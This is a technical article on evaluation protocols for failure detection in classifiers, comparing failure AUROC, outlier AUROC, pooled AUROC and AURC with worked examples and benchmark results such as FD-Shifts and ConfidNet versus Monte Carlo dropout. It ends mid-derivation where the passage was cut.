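# Scoring Misclassified and Novel Inputs Together: Evaluation Protocols for Failure Detection in Classifiers

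## Classifiers that can refuse to answer, and the ways they fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It may sort photographs by species, or tissue slides into healthy and cancerous. By default it answers for every input, including a blurred photograph, a slide from a laboratory with a different scanner, and a picture of something not on its list. Where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as in medicine or driving, engineers can let the system abstain and pass the doubtful case to a person. Failure detection is the task of identifying the inputs the classifier would get wrong.

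To compare two methods of failure detection, researchers need an evaluation protocol: a test set, a rule for what counts as a failure, and a formula for scoring the results. They have long agreed on the purpose of failure detection, but they agree much less on the protocol. The main dispute is whether the same test should include both mix-ups between known classes and inputs from unknown classes.

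### Predict, rank, reject

The reject option dates from the early years of machine pattern recognition. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) treated reading badly printed or noisy characters as a statistical decision problem and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

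Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a refusal a loss of c, and a right answer no loss. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so refusing has the lower expected loss when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the system answers only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

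Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. In real problems they are usually unknown, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimates were far off. A more important problem here is that probabilities over the known classes add up to one, so no probability is left for an input that belongs to none of them.

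Modern systems use a confidence score in place of the true probability. The classifier predicts a class for the input x, and a second function gives that prediction a score g(x), with higher scores meaning more trustworthy predictions. The designer sets a threshold τ, and the system returns the prediction if g(x) ≥ τ and rejects the input otherwise.

The simplest confidence score, the softmax baseline, needs only the network's existing output. The last layer of a neural classifier usually applies the softmax function, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one, and the baseline takes the largest of them as the score. These numbers look like probabilities but are often inaccurate as probabilities. That need not matter for rejection, because a confidence score only has to put the predictions in the right order, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) observe in *Selective Classification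 for Deep Neural Networks*.

### Coverage, selective risk and silent failure

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that has learned to tell apes from bears and is then shown some pictures unlike its training data. The table uses this classifier and several of the paper's pictures, with made-up scores, to illustrate the quantities.

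| Rank | Input | Prediction | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ape, familiar | ape | 0.99 | correct |
| 2 | Bear, familiar | bear | 0.97 | correct |
| 3 | House number | bear | 0.95 | failure |
| 4 | Bear, familiar | bear | 0.92 | correct |
| 5 | Ape of an unseen breed | ape | 0.88 | correct |
| 6 | Ape, familiar | bear | 0.81 | failure |
| 7 | Bear, blurred photograph | bear | 0.76 | correct |
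| 8 | Meerkat | ape | 0.70 | failure |
| 9 | Ape of another unseen breed | bear | 0.62 | failure |
| 10 | Bear, familiar | bear | 0.55 | correct |

Set the threshold at 0.75 and the system answers on the first seven inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs that get an answer, here 7/10. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted inputs only:

selective risk = accepted failures ÷ accepted inputs

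Two of the seven accepted answers are wrong (the house number and the familiar ape at rank 6), so the selective risk is 2/7, or about 29%. Both are silent failures, meaning that the system gives a wrong answer without any warning. The threshold rejected the meerkat and the misclassified ape at rank 9, but it also rejected the last bear, which the classifier had labeled correctly. Without a threshold, coverage would be 100% and the selective risk would be 4/10.

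A stricter threshold usually lowers selective risk, but not always. At a threshold of 0.90, the system accepts four inputs and gets one wrong, the house number, for a selective risk of 25%. At 0.94, it rejects the correctly classified bear at rank 4 but still accepts the house number, so the risk rises to 33%. Rejection reduces the error rate only to the extent that the score ranks failures below correct predictions.

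El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined coverage and selective risk in general form, as averages over the input distribution, and adopted the name "selective classification" for the approach. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) is one of the summary scores in dispute. A designer who needs a single threshold can assign a penalty to rejection, as Chow did, cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proves that these three formulations lead to the same prediction strategy.

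The choice of confidence score can matter a great deal. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax baseline with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as uncertainty. On the small photographs of the CIFAR datasets, the two scores gave nearly identical curves. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the softmax baseline had an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while dropout had an error rate of more than 20%.

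Geifman and El-Yaniv also wrote a procedure that picks the threshold for a desired error rate. Their CIFAR-10 network was right about 93.5% of the time. With the error limit set at 1%, the procedure kept 78.6% coverage on held-out images, with an actual error of 0.92%. The procedure's guarantee applies only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold. When Jaeger and colleagues ran the procedure on CIFAR-100 with a different confidence score, it worked on ordinary test images but began to fail when they corrupted the images.

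### Where failures come from

Some failures, such as the one on the ape at rank 6, occur on familiar inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. The picture may not show enough of the animal to identify it, or the network may fit the data badly.

Covariate shift changes the inputs but leaves the true label among the known classes. Examples include blur, a new hospital's scanner, and a satellite image taken in a different season. In an example from Jaeger and colleagues, two pictures show apes of breeds missing from the training data. The correct label is still "ape", and a good classifier may well predict it.

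Inputs can also be novel, meaning that their true class was not among the training classes. The literature calls the meerkat a case of "near" or semantic novelty, because it is another animal in a photograph and so still fits the setting of the task. With a house number the whole context has changed, which makes it "far" or non-semantic novelty.

Any prediction on a novel input is a failure by definition, because a prediction fails when it differs from the true class and the classifier can only predict classes on its list. A classifier trained on apes and bears will mislabel a meerkat however high its confidence, and better training on apes and bears cannot help. Unless the meerkat class is added, the system can only usefully reject the input.

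Under covariate shift, whether an input counts as a failure depends on whether the classifier gets it right. The apes at ranks 5 and 9 both belong to unseen breeds, but the network classifies only the first correctly. A detector that rejected both as unusual would discard a correct prediction, and a more robust network might get the second right too.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore prefer the label "failure" to "outlier" when the goal is to catch a classifier's mistakes. People can reasonably disagree about how much blur makes an image of a bear an outlier, and settling that would not tell them whether the prediction was right. Labeling failures avoids the question. It still requires someone to know the true class of each test input and to decide which inputs fall outside the known classes, but an ordinary accuracy test on known classes already requires most of that.

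### AUROC as a count of pairs

Comparing two confidence scores at a single threshold can mislead, because their ranking may change at another threshold. Evaluations usually avoid this problem by using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For failure detection, the curve plots the share of correct predictions the system accepts against the share of failures it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

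The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half. A confidence score that ranks predictions at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every correct prediction above every failure has an AUROC of 1.

The table has six correct predictions and four failures, which makes 24 pairs. A pair is in the right order when the correct prediction ranks above the failure. The house number has two correct predictions above it, the misread familiar ape four, the meerkat five and the last ape five. That makes 16 pairs in the right order, and a failure AUROC of 16/24, or 0.67. The same count gives the area under the curve, because each correct prediction moves the curve one step up and each failure moves it one step to the right, so the column under each rightward step is as tall as the number of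 correct predictions passed so far. Hanley and McNeil showed in 1982 that this area is equivalent to the Wilcoxon statistic for comparing two groups by rank, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* recounts.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence value doesn't change it. Because it is an average over pairs, it also stays the same if the test set contains ten copies of each failure instead of one, even though the system's error rate would be far higher.

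The score therefore depends on which inputs are paired. The 0.67 is a pooled figure that counts novel inputs as failures. Among familiar inputs alone, there are four correct predictions and one failure, and three of the four pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.75. An outlier AUROC instead measures how often a familiar input, rightly or wrongly classified, outranks a novel one. Five familiar inputs and two novel ones make ten pairs, of which six are in the right order, giving 0.60. One of those six pairs has the misread ape at rank 6 above the meerkat, so confidence in a wrong answer raises the score.

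### Four fields with one aim

The split between these scores can be traced to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel worried that classifiers "fail silently", and posed two related problems. The first is predicting whether a classifier will get a test example wrong, and the second is predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

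The softmax baseline detected both misclassified and novel inputs better than its reputation suggests. Its scores were a bad direct measure of confidence, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise 91% confidence, but they were useful for ranking inputs. On CIFAR-10, the baseline separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of scene photographs and noise with an AUROC of 96%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87% and 90%.

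The paper reports the two sets of results in separate tables. It is also slightly inconsistent about the second task, describing the in-distribution examples once as the correctly classified test examples and once as all test examples. Including all of them gives a method credit for being confident in its misclassifications, and later work computes outlier AUROC this way.

Out-of-distribution detection grew from the second problem. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term and with showing how to evaluate such detectors on existing datasets. One early successor, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), used the softmax method as its baseline and addressed only this problem. Research on misclassification detection continued with the first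 problem and kept using failure AUROC on familiar test images.

Work on selective classification, from Chow through El-Yaniv, reported risk and coverage at chosen thresholds, mostly on familiar inputs. Research on uncertainty quantification had the broader goal of making a network's probabilities meaningful. Its usual scores, such as the negative log-likelihood, measure ranking and calibration together (calibration means that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time). These scores apply only to methods that output class probabilities, so they can't evaluate many confidence scores.

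Researchers did borrow some ideas and tests across these fields. Geifman and El-Yaniv used Monte Carlo dropout, which came from uncertainty research, for rejection. A few studies tested uncertainty estimates on corrupted images, or selective prediction on text from a new domain. Still, Jaeger and colleagues found four literatures with almost the same stated goal but different tests. As an example, they cite the strong technical similarities between ConfidNet from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification, and a confidence-learning method by DeVries and Taylor from out-of-distribution detection. They report that nobody had compared the three before their study.

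## Why separate AUROC scores can pick the worse method

The four fields report different metrics, so someone choosing a confidence score may have both a failure AUROC on familiar inputs and an outlier AUROC for each candidate. A candidate that leads on both can still let through more wrong answers than its rival when misclassified and novel inputs arrive together. When two methods use differently trained classifiers, failure AUROC can also be higher for the method with the worse classifier.

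### What each score counts

Test inputs fall into three groups: familiar inputs that the classifier gets right (C), familiar inputs that it misclassifies (M), and novel inputs (O, for out-of-distribution). The example below leaves out inputs under covariate shift.

An AUROC is the fraction of pairs that are ordered correctly, so three probabilities fully describe what these scores measure. P(C above M) is the probability that a random correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a random misclassified familiar input. P(C above O) and P(M above O) are the same probabilities for correct predictions against novel inputs and for misclassified familiar inputs against novel inputs.

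The failure AUROC on familiar inputs is simply P(C above M). For the outlier AUROC, we draw one familiar input and one novel input. The familiar one is a correct prediction with probability acc, the classifier's accuracy on familiar inputs, and a misclassified one otherwise. That gives:

outlier AUROC = acc · P(C above O) + (1 − acc) · P(M above O)

For the pooled failure AUROC, we draw one correct prediction and one failure of either kind. Let w be the share of misclassified familiar inputs among all failures, which depends on how many novel inputs the designer puts in the test set. Then:

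pooled failure AUROC = w · P(C above M) + (1 − w) · P(C above O)

The pooled score does not include P(M above O), because both inputs in such a pair are failures that the system should reject, and their relative order doesn't matter. The outlier AUROC does include this term, so a method can raise that score by assigning high confidence to its errors.

The weight on this term is the classifier's error rate, so it is 5% at 95% accuracy but 25% at 75% accuracy. Suppose a confidence score at 75% accuracy ranks every correct prediction above every failure, and ranks the misclassified inputs below the novel ones. It detects failures perfectly, but its outlier AUROC is only 0.75. Another score might rank all familiar inputs above all novel ones, but rank the misclassified inputs above the correctly classified ones. Its outlier AUROC is 1, although its failure AUROC on familiar inputs is 0.

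### Two methods and twenty inputs

In this example, a classifier makes eight correct predictions and two errors on familiar inputs, and is also given ten novel inputs. Methods A and B are two confidence scores for it. The table lists their rankings with the most confident prediction first, so "5C, 1M" means five correct predictions followed by one misclassified input.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
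| Ranking | 5C, 1M, 2C, 1O, 1C, 9O, 1M | 7C, 2M, 10O, 1C |
| P(C above M), the failure AUROC on familiar inputs | 13/16 = 0.8125 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| P(C above O) | 79/80 = 0.9875 | 70/80 = 0.875 |
| P(M above O) | 10/20 = 0.5 | 20/20 = 1 |
| Outlier AUROC | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Pooled failure AUROC | 0.958 | 0.875 |
| Failures accepted at 50% coverage | 2 | 3 |

Method B scores higher on both separate AUROCs. With an accuracy of 0.8, its outlier AUROC is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.90, while A's is 0.8 × 0.9875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.89. The second term adds 0.20 for B, which ranks both misclassified inputs above all the novel ones, but only 0.10 for A, which ranks one of its misclassified inputs at the very bottom, as a failure detector should.

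In the pooled task, two of the twelve failures are misclassified familiar inputs, so w is 1/6. A scores 1/6 × 0.8125 + 5/6 × 0.9875 = 0.958 and B scores 0.875. B's main error is ranking one correct prediction last, below all twelve failures. This also lowers B's outlier AUROC, but the credit that metric gives for P(M above O) more than offsets the loss.

Averaging the two separate scores does not fix the problem, because B still scores higher, with 0.888 against 0.851 for A. Changing the weights cannot reverse the order either, because B is ahead on both scores.

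Readers cannot calculate the pooled score from the two separate scores, even if they also know the accuracy and the make-up of the test set. A third ranking (6C, 1M, 2C, 10O, 1M) has the same separate scores as B, with a failure AUROC of 0.875 on familiar inputs and an outlier AUROC of 0.90. But its pooled failure AUROC is 94/96, or 0.979, while B's is 0.875.

At 50% coverage, A accepts eight correct predictions, one misclassified input and one novel input, while B accepts seven correct predictions, both misclassified inputs and one novel input. A accepts one fewer failure than B at every coverage from 50% to 95%. B does better at 30% and 35% coverage, where it accepts no failures and A accepts one. A designer who planned to reject two-thirds of all inputs would be right to prefer B, but a pooled AUROC would not show this.

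### The same effect in benchmark results

The example is built to produce a reversal, but P(M above O) also affects published comparisons. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested nine out-of-distribution detection algorithms on 13 network architectures, for both new-class detection and failure detection. It concludes that modern algorithms scored better on earlier benchmarks only "by ignoring incorrect ID examples", meaning that they left misclassified in-distribution (ID), or familiar, inputs with high scores and did not get better at detecting novel ones. On a new set of images chosen to differ mainly in class, they detected new classes hardly better than the softmax baseline.

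To measure the effect on rankings, Jaeger and colleagues compared the usual outlier AUROC with a version that removes misclassified familiar inputs from the test, leaving only P(C above O). On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, they held out 40% of the classes as novel and tested nine confidence scores on a vision transformer. Predictive entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, ranked seventh by the usual outlier AUROC and first after the misclassified inputs were removed. The largest raw output averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs fell from first to eighth.

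The difference is smaller than these ranks make it look: on P(C above O), predictive entropy scored 0.866 and the dropout method 0.844. Still, someone choosing a method by outlier AUROC would have picked the dropout method, which was worse at separating correct predictions from novel inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the same change never moved a confidence score by more than two places. This fits the formula, because the classifiers were right at least 94% of the time on familiar images, so P(M above O) had little weight. On iWildCam, classifiers trained on all the classes were right only about 68% to 77% of the time.

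### When the method changes the classifier

Pooling removes the reward for confident errors, but it does not solve another problem with failure AUROC, which arises when the compared methods make different predictions. A method that adds dropout or uses a different loss function can change which inputs the classifier gets wrong. The failure-detection test labels each input by whether the classifier got it wrong, so these methods are scored against different labels.

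Two hypothetical systems rank the same ten familiar inputs in the same order. The classifier in system X makes one error, at rank 6. Five of its nine correct predictions rank above the error, so the failure AUROC is 5/9, or 0.56. The classifier in system Y makes the same error and two more, at ranks 9 and 10. Its failure AUROC is 19/21, or 0.90. The two extra errors raise the AUROC because they are at the bottom of the ranking, where they are easy to detect.

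System Y makes every mistake that X makes and two others. It never accepts fewer failures than X at the same coverage, and without any rejection it gives three wrong answers instead of one. Yet Y has a much higher failure AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the same flaw with three methods that give identical confidence scores. The method that lowers the classifier's accuracy gets the highest failure AUROC.

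Other researchers had noticed this problem. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that AUROCs for misclassification detection are not comparable between models because "every model induces its own binary classification problem." *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) repeats the warning in almost the same words.

The area under the precision-recall curve, another common score, depends even more directly on the error rate. When failures are the class to detect, precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are failures, so even random flagging has higher precision if the classifier makes more errors. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that an increase in this score may come from better detection or from a higher error rate. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the score is typically highest at the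 start of training, when the classifier is least accurate.

Failure AUROC still gives a fair comparison when the confidence scores come from one trained network and leave its predictions unchanged, because all the scores are then evaluated on the same failures. But limiting the comparison in this way excludes every method that changes the classifier, and those methods may be worth using. Reporting accuracy next to failure AUROC at least exposes the problem, though it doesn't show how many points of accuracy a given gain in AUROC is worth.

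### ConfidNet against Monte Carlo dropout

FD-Shifts, the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, includes a real example of this trade-off. ConfidNet adds a second network to a trained classifier and trains it to predict the probability the classifier assigns to the true class. This prediction is the confidence score. The original ConfidNet paper reported a higher failure AUROC for ConfidNet than for Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed the result.

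They also measured accuracy and AURC, which averages the selective risk over all coverages. The table gives their results on familiar test images. Monte Carlo dropout here averages the softmax outputs of 50 runs and uses the highest average as the confidence score.

| | ConfidNet, CIFAR-100 | Dropout, CIFAR-100 | ConfidNet, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.3% | 75.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
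| Failure AUROC | 0.889 | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.941 |
| AURC × 1000 (lower is better) | 72.7 | 67.0 | 5.32 | 5.23 |
| Rank by failure AUROC, of 12 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Rank by AURC, of 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranks its failures better than dropout does, but it has more of them. Its lower accuracy means about 200 extra errors on the 9,000 test images. Averaged over all coverages, 7.3% of the accepted answers are wrong with ConfidNet and 6.7% with dropout. Even the plain softmax baseline has a lower AURC than ConfidNet, at 70.2.

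The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker evidence. Jaeger and colleagues call dropout superior there too, but the AURC values differ by less than 2% and are averages over only five training runs. For CIFAR-10, the table supports only the conclusion that ConfidNet ranked first in failure AUROC without having a lower risk.

Dropout's higher accuracy probably comes from averaging 50 runs at test time, which can change the predicted class. Jaeger and colleagues attribute it to a beneficial effect on training, but they trained the classifier under ConfidNet with dropout too. Under either explanation, the two methods answer some inputs differently and so have different failures to detect.

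The gap grows when the images have corruptions such as blur and noise. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ConfidNet again ranks first by failure AUROC (0.846, versus 0.821 for dropout), but its accuracy is lower (44.9% versus 48.8%) and it ranks eighth by AURC.

A less accurate classifier can also have the better AURC if its confidence score is good enough. On familiar images from CAMELYON-17, a collection of tissue images, ConfidNet has an accuracy of 94.0% and dropout 95.2%. But ConfidNet's failure AUROC is 0.956, against 0.906 for dropout, and this time the advantage is large enough to outweigh its lower accuracy. Its AURC × 1000 is 5.04, against 6.93 for dropout.

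The two measures agree better when novel inputs dominate. For CIFAR-100 networks tested on novel images from the TinyImageNet collection, failure AUROC and AURC put all 12 scores in the same order. Every classifier fails on every novel input, so changing the classifier changes few of the labels. (For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues had removed the misclassified familiar images.)

### When outlier AUROC is the right score

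The labels used to compute outlier AUROC don't depend on the classifier, because an input is either familiar or novel whatever the network predicts. For this reason, *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* accepts AUROC comparisons between models for many novelty-detection problems, but rejects them for misclassification. It makes an exception for adversarial attacks, where someone alters the inputs to fool a particular model, because each model then has a different test set.

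Outlier AUROC also suits anomaly detection. A factory may have thousands of unlabeled pictures of normal products and want an alarm when a product looks different. There is no classification task, so there is no wrong class to predict and no failure in the sense used here. Jaeger and colleagues accept the outlier label for such problems.

The same argument can apply even where a classifier exists. A biologist searching camera images for species missing from the training set wants novel animals at the bottom of the ranking. A known species that the classifier misidentifies is a false alarm in that search, so it is useful to rank it above the novel animals. P(M above O) measures part of what the biologist wants here.

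Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers start from a labeled classification task and promise safe use of the classifier, but test only whether a method detects a change in the data.

### The critique that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept the detection of novel inputs as a goal but argue that a classifier trained only on known classes is the wrong tool for it. Learning to tell cats from dogs doesn't require a network to learn what distinguishes both from an airplane. If the airplane shares features that separate cats from dogs, the network may label it as one of them with high confidence.

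Li and colleagues divide the usual methods into two families and argue that neither tests whether an input came from a different distribution. Methods based on features, the network's internal description of an input, check whether that description lies far from the training data. Methods based on logits, the network's raw class outputs, check whether those outputs leave the label uncertain.

In one experiment, a small network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested on dogs to show how features can fail. The network was 95% accurate on its three training classes, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. A standard distance measure separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

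On ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem a better distance measure could fix. They trained a linear "oracle" to separate familiar from novel features using examples of both, which an ordinary detector never has. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC fell over 5% short of the maximum on a difficult set of novel images. They call this gap irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear separation, and a nonlinear method might find differences that the oracle missed.

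Features that contain the right information may not be enough, because a detector also needs a way to identify which features matter. When Li and colleagues used the novel test images to select the most useful directions, the distance measure's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked for one set of novel images made detection worse on others.

Methods based on logits distinguish poorly between uncertainty about the label and novelty. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several classes, so uncertainty about their labels is justified even though the pictures are familiar. Logit-based scores separated these pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Photographs of striped textures caused the opposite error, because the network was as confident on this novel class as on familiar images.

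These findings are less serious when the detector is meant to catch failures, because the confusion that Li and colleagues criticize is then partly an advantage. A picture with several objects is easy to misclassify, and the system should reject it if the classifier gets it wrong. Outlier AUROC counts a low score for that misclassified picture as a mistake, while failure AUROC counts it as a success.

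The result on dogs is a problem under either protocol. If dogs and cats have nearly the same features, a threshold on any confidence score computed from those features will accept many dogs that the classifier calls cats, unless it also rejects many real cats. Pooling the failures would count this weakness against the method, but it wouldn't give the network any new information for telling dogs from cats.

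A language test in the paper shows how far the two goals can diverge. Li and colleagues took a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested it on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of SNLI pairs. The paper counts these as missed detections, but SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and accepting a pair is a failure only if the model misclassifies it.

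Li and colleagues also tested common fixes, with limited success. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on unrelated images, improved the detection of most novel classes but reduced accuracy on images under covariate shift by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class helped only when the novel inputs at test time resembled the examples used in training. A network trained to put cups and skyscrapers in that class also recognized bottles and cans as novel, but not hamsters or mice, which were closer to its known class of porcupines.

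Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, did not solve the problem either. In one test, Li and colleagues deliberately made such a model fit the familiar data less well, and it detected novel inputs better. They argue that we can't infer from an input's low probability under the training distribution whether another source would have produced it more often.

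Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should cope with changed inputs or flag them. For noisy images, or images from another hospital, they think many users would rather have a correct answer than a warning. Jaeger and colleagues agree on this point, but the two groups differ on what a detector should estimate. Li and colleagues want the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, whereas failure detection requires the probability that the prediction is wrong.

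A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), discusses the critique and describes its own findings as complementary. It reports the same kind of gap between ordinary detectors and an oracle that has seen novel data, and it supports the finding that a worse fit to familiar features can improve detection. It focuses mainly on a mistake in one benchmark, whose supposedly novel inputs included a class from the training set. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The same mistake would spoil a pooled test, because correct predictions on the trained class would count as failures.

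## The area under the risk-coverage curve

AURC depends only on each test input's confidence score and whether the classifier got that input right. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) proposed it in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* because researchers had no agreed way to compare confidence scores.

### From a ranking to a number

To calculate AURC, sort the N test inputs from most to least confident. Accept the first one and record the selective risk, which is 0 if the prediction is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Then accept the second, record the error rate among the two, and continue until the system accepts everything. The last recorded value is the classifier's ordinary error rate. AURC is the average of all N values:

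AURC = (1/N) · Σ (failures among the k most confident inputs) ÷ k, for k from 1 to N

The table applies this to methods A and B from the twenty-input example, in which twelve of the predictions are failures.

| Inputs accepted | Coverage | A: failures | A: selective risk | B: failures | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 35% | 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 40% | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.13 |
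| 10 | 50% | 2 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 75% | 7 | 0.47 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 19 | 95% | 11 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 100% | 12 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 |

The selective risks over all twenty steps add up to 5.51 for A and 5.92 for B. Dividing by 20 gives an AURC of 0.275 for A and 0.296 for B. Lower is better, so A scores better on AURC, as it did on the pooled failure AUROC, although B was ahead on both separate AUROCs.

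The two curves cross, which the average doesn't show. B has the lower risk at 30% and 35% coverage. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, warn that when curves cross, the better method depends on the operating point, and AURC can't show this. They mention an alternative, which is to fix the required accuracy and report the highest coverage that achieves it. If the system may make no errors, B can answer 35% of the inputs and A 25%. If a quarter of the accepted answers may be wrong, A can answer 50% and B 45%.

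### The best value a ranking can reach

Even a perfect confidence score has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because at full coverage the system accepts all of them. The best possible ranking puts every failure below every correct prediction. With accuracy acc, the selective risk is then zero until coverage reaches acc. At a higher coverage u, the system has accepted all the correct predictions plus failures that make up u − acc of the test set. The selective risk is (u − acc)/u, or 1 − acc/u. Integrating this from acc to 1 gives:

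optimal AURC = (1 − acc) + acc · ln(acc)

The formula gives 0.0013 at 95% accuracy, 0.034 at 75%, and 0.233 in the twenty-input example, where the classifier is right on 40% of all inputs.

The integral treats the test set as infinitely large. For a finite test set, we can sum the steps instead, which gives 0.248 with only twenty inputs. The difference shrinks quickly as the test set grows. For a CIFAR-100 network with an error rate of about 29% on 10,000 test images, Geifman and colleagues got 0.04802 from the sum and 0.04800 from the integral.

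### Excess AURC and the influence of accuracy

Geifman and colleagues wanted a measure of the confidence score that would allow comparisons across different problems, so they subtracted the optimum. They named the result excess AURC:

excess AURC = AURC − (1 − acc) − acc · ln(acc)

A perfect ranking scores zero. Using the exact sum for the optimum, A has an excess of 0.027 and B of 0.048.

Jaeger and colleagues state this formula incorrectly in the FD-Shifts paper. They print two expressions as equal, one that adds acc · log(acc) to AURC and one that subtracts it. Both omit the term (1 − acc), so neither gives zero for a perfect ranking. At 75% accuracy, the first gives −0.18 for a perfect ranking and the second gives 0.25. Their main comparisons use plain AURC, so the error does not affect them.

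Geifman and colleagues tracked the excess AURC of a CIFAR-100 network during training. For the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence, excess AURC fell and then rose again. The final network was among the worst at ranking these images, and snapshots from around epoch 130 did better. For the 5,000 images with the lowest confidence, excess AURC kept falling until training ended. Based on this result, they built a method that takes each input's confidence from an earlier or later snapshot, depending on the input.

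Excess AURC still depends on accuracy. A confidence score that ranks inputs at random has, on average, the same selective risk at every coverage, so its AURC equals the error rate, 1 − acc. Subtracting the optimal AURC leaves an excess of −acc · ln(acc). For equally uninformative rankings, the excess is therefore 0.216 at 75% accuracy, more than four times the 0.049 at 95% accuracy.

The same thing happens with a useful score. Suppose a score puts 60% of the correct predictions and 10% of the failures in an upper group, puts the rest in a lower group, and orders the predictions within each group at random. Its failure AUROC is 0.75 at any accuracy. The table shows the effect of changing the accuracy with ranking quality held fixed.

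| | 75% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.117 | 0.019 |
| Optimal AURC | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Excess AURC | 0.083 | 0.018 |
| Excess AURC of a random score | 0.216 | 0.049 |
| Normalized AURC | 0.38 | 0.37 |

This score has a worse excess AURC at 75% accuracy than a random ranking has at 95%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) credits Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) and Cattelan and Silva with showing that excess AURC remains sensitive to the classifier's performance. Subtracting the best achievable AURC sets the best value to zero at every accuracy, but the gap between the best ranking and a random one can still change with accuracy.

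Cattelan and Silva therefore divide by that distance:

normalized AURC = (AURC − optimal AURC) ÷ (error rate − optimal AURC)

A perfect ranking now scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average, at any accuracy. The last row of the table shows that this removes most but not quite all of the influence of accuracy on the two-group score. For a fixed classifier and test set, the three versions of AURC rank confidence scores in the same order, because the optimum and the error rate don't depend on which confidence score is used.

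Cattelan and Silva used the normalized version to study 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Some were accurate, but their confidence scores were very poor at separating correct predictions from errors. For one of them, EfficientNet-V2-XL, the selective risk was at least 5% at every coverage, and it rose again when the system accepted only the most confident predictions. When they changed only the confidence score, by rescaling the raw outputs for each image and taking the largest, the same network reached a selective risk of 2% at 55.3% coverage.

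Across the 84 classifiers, a simple adjustment of this kind cut normalized AURC by up to 62%, using no more than one labeled image per class for tuning. Afterwards, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it did at selective classification. This suggests that part of the difference between published classifiers comes from badly chosen confidence scores and can be removed with little labeled data. The study mainly covers familiar inputs, although Cattelan and Silva report that the gains persisted under distribution shift.

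### The cost of a failure at each rank

AURC is also a weighted count of failures. A failure at rank t raises the selective risk by 1/k at every step k from t onward, because it is then one of k accepted inputs. At earlier steps it has no effect. Averaging over all N steps gives its contribution to AURC, which Traub and colleagues derive in the same way:

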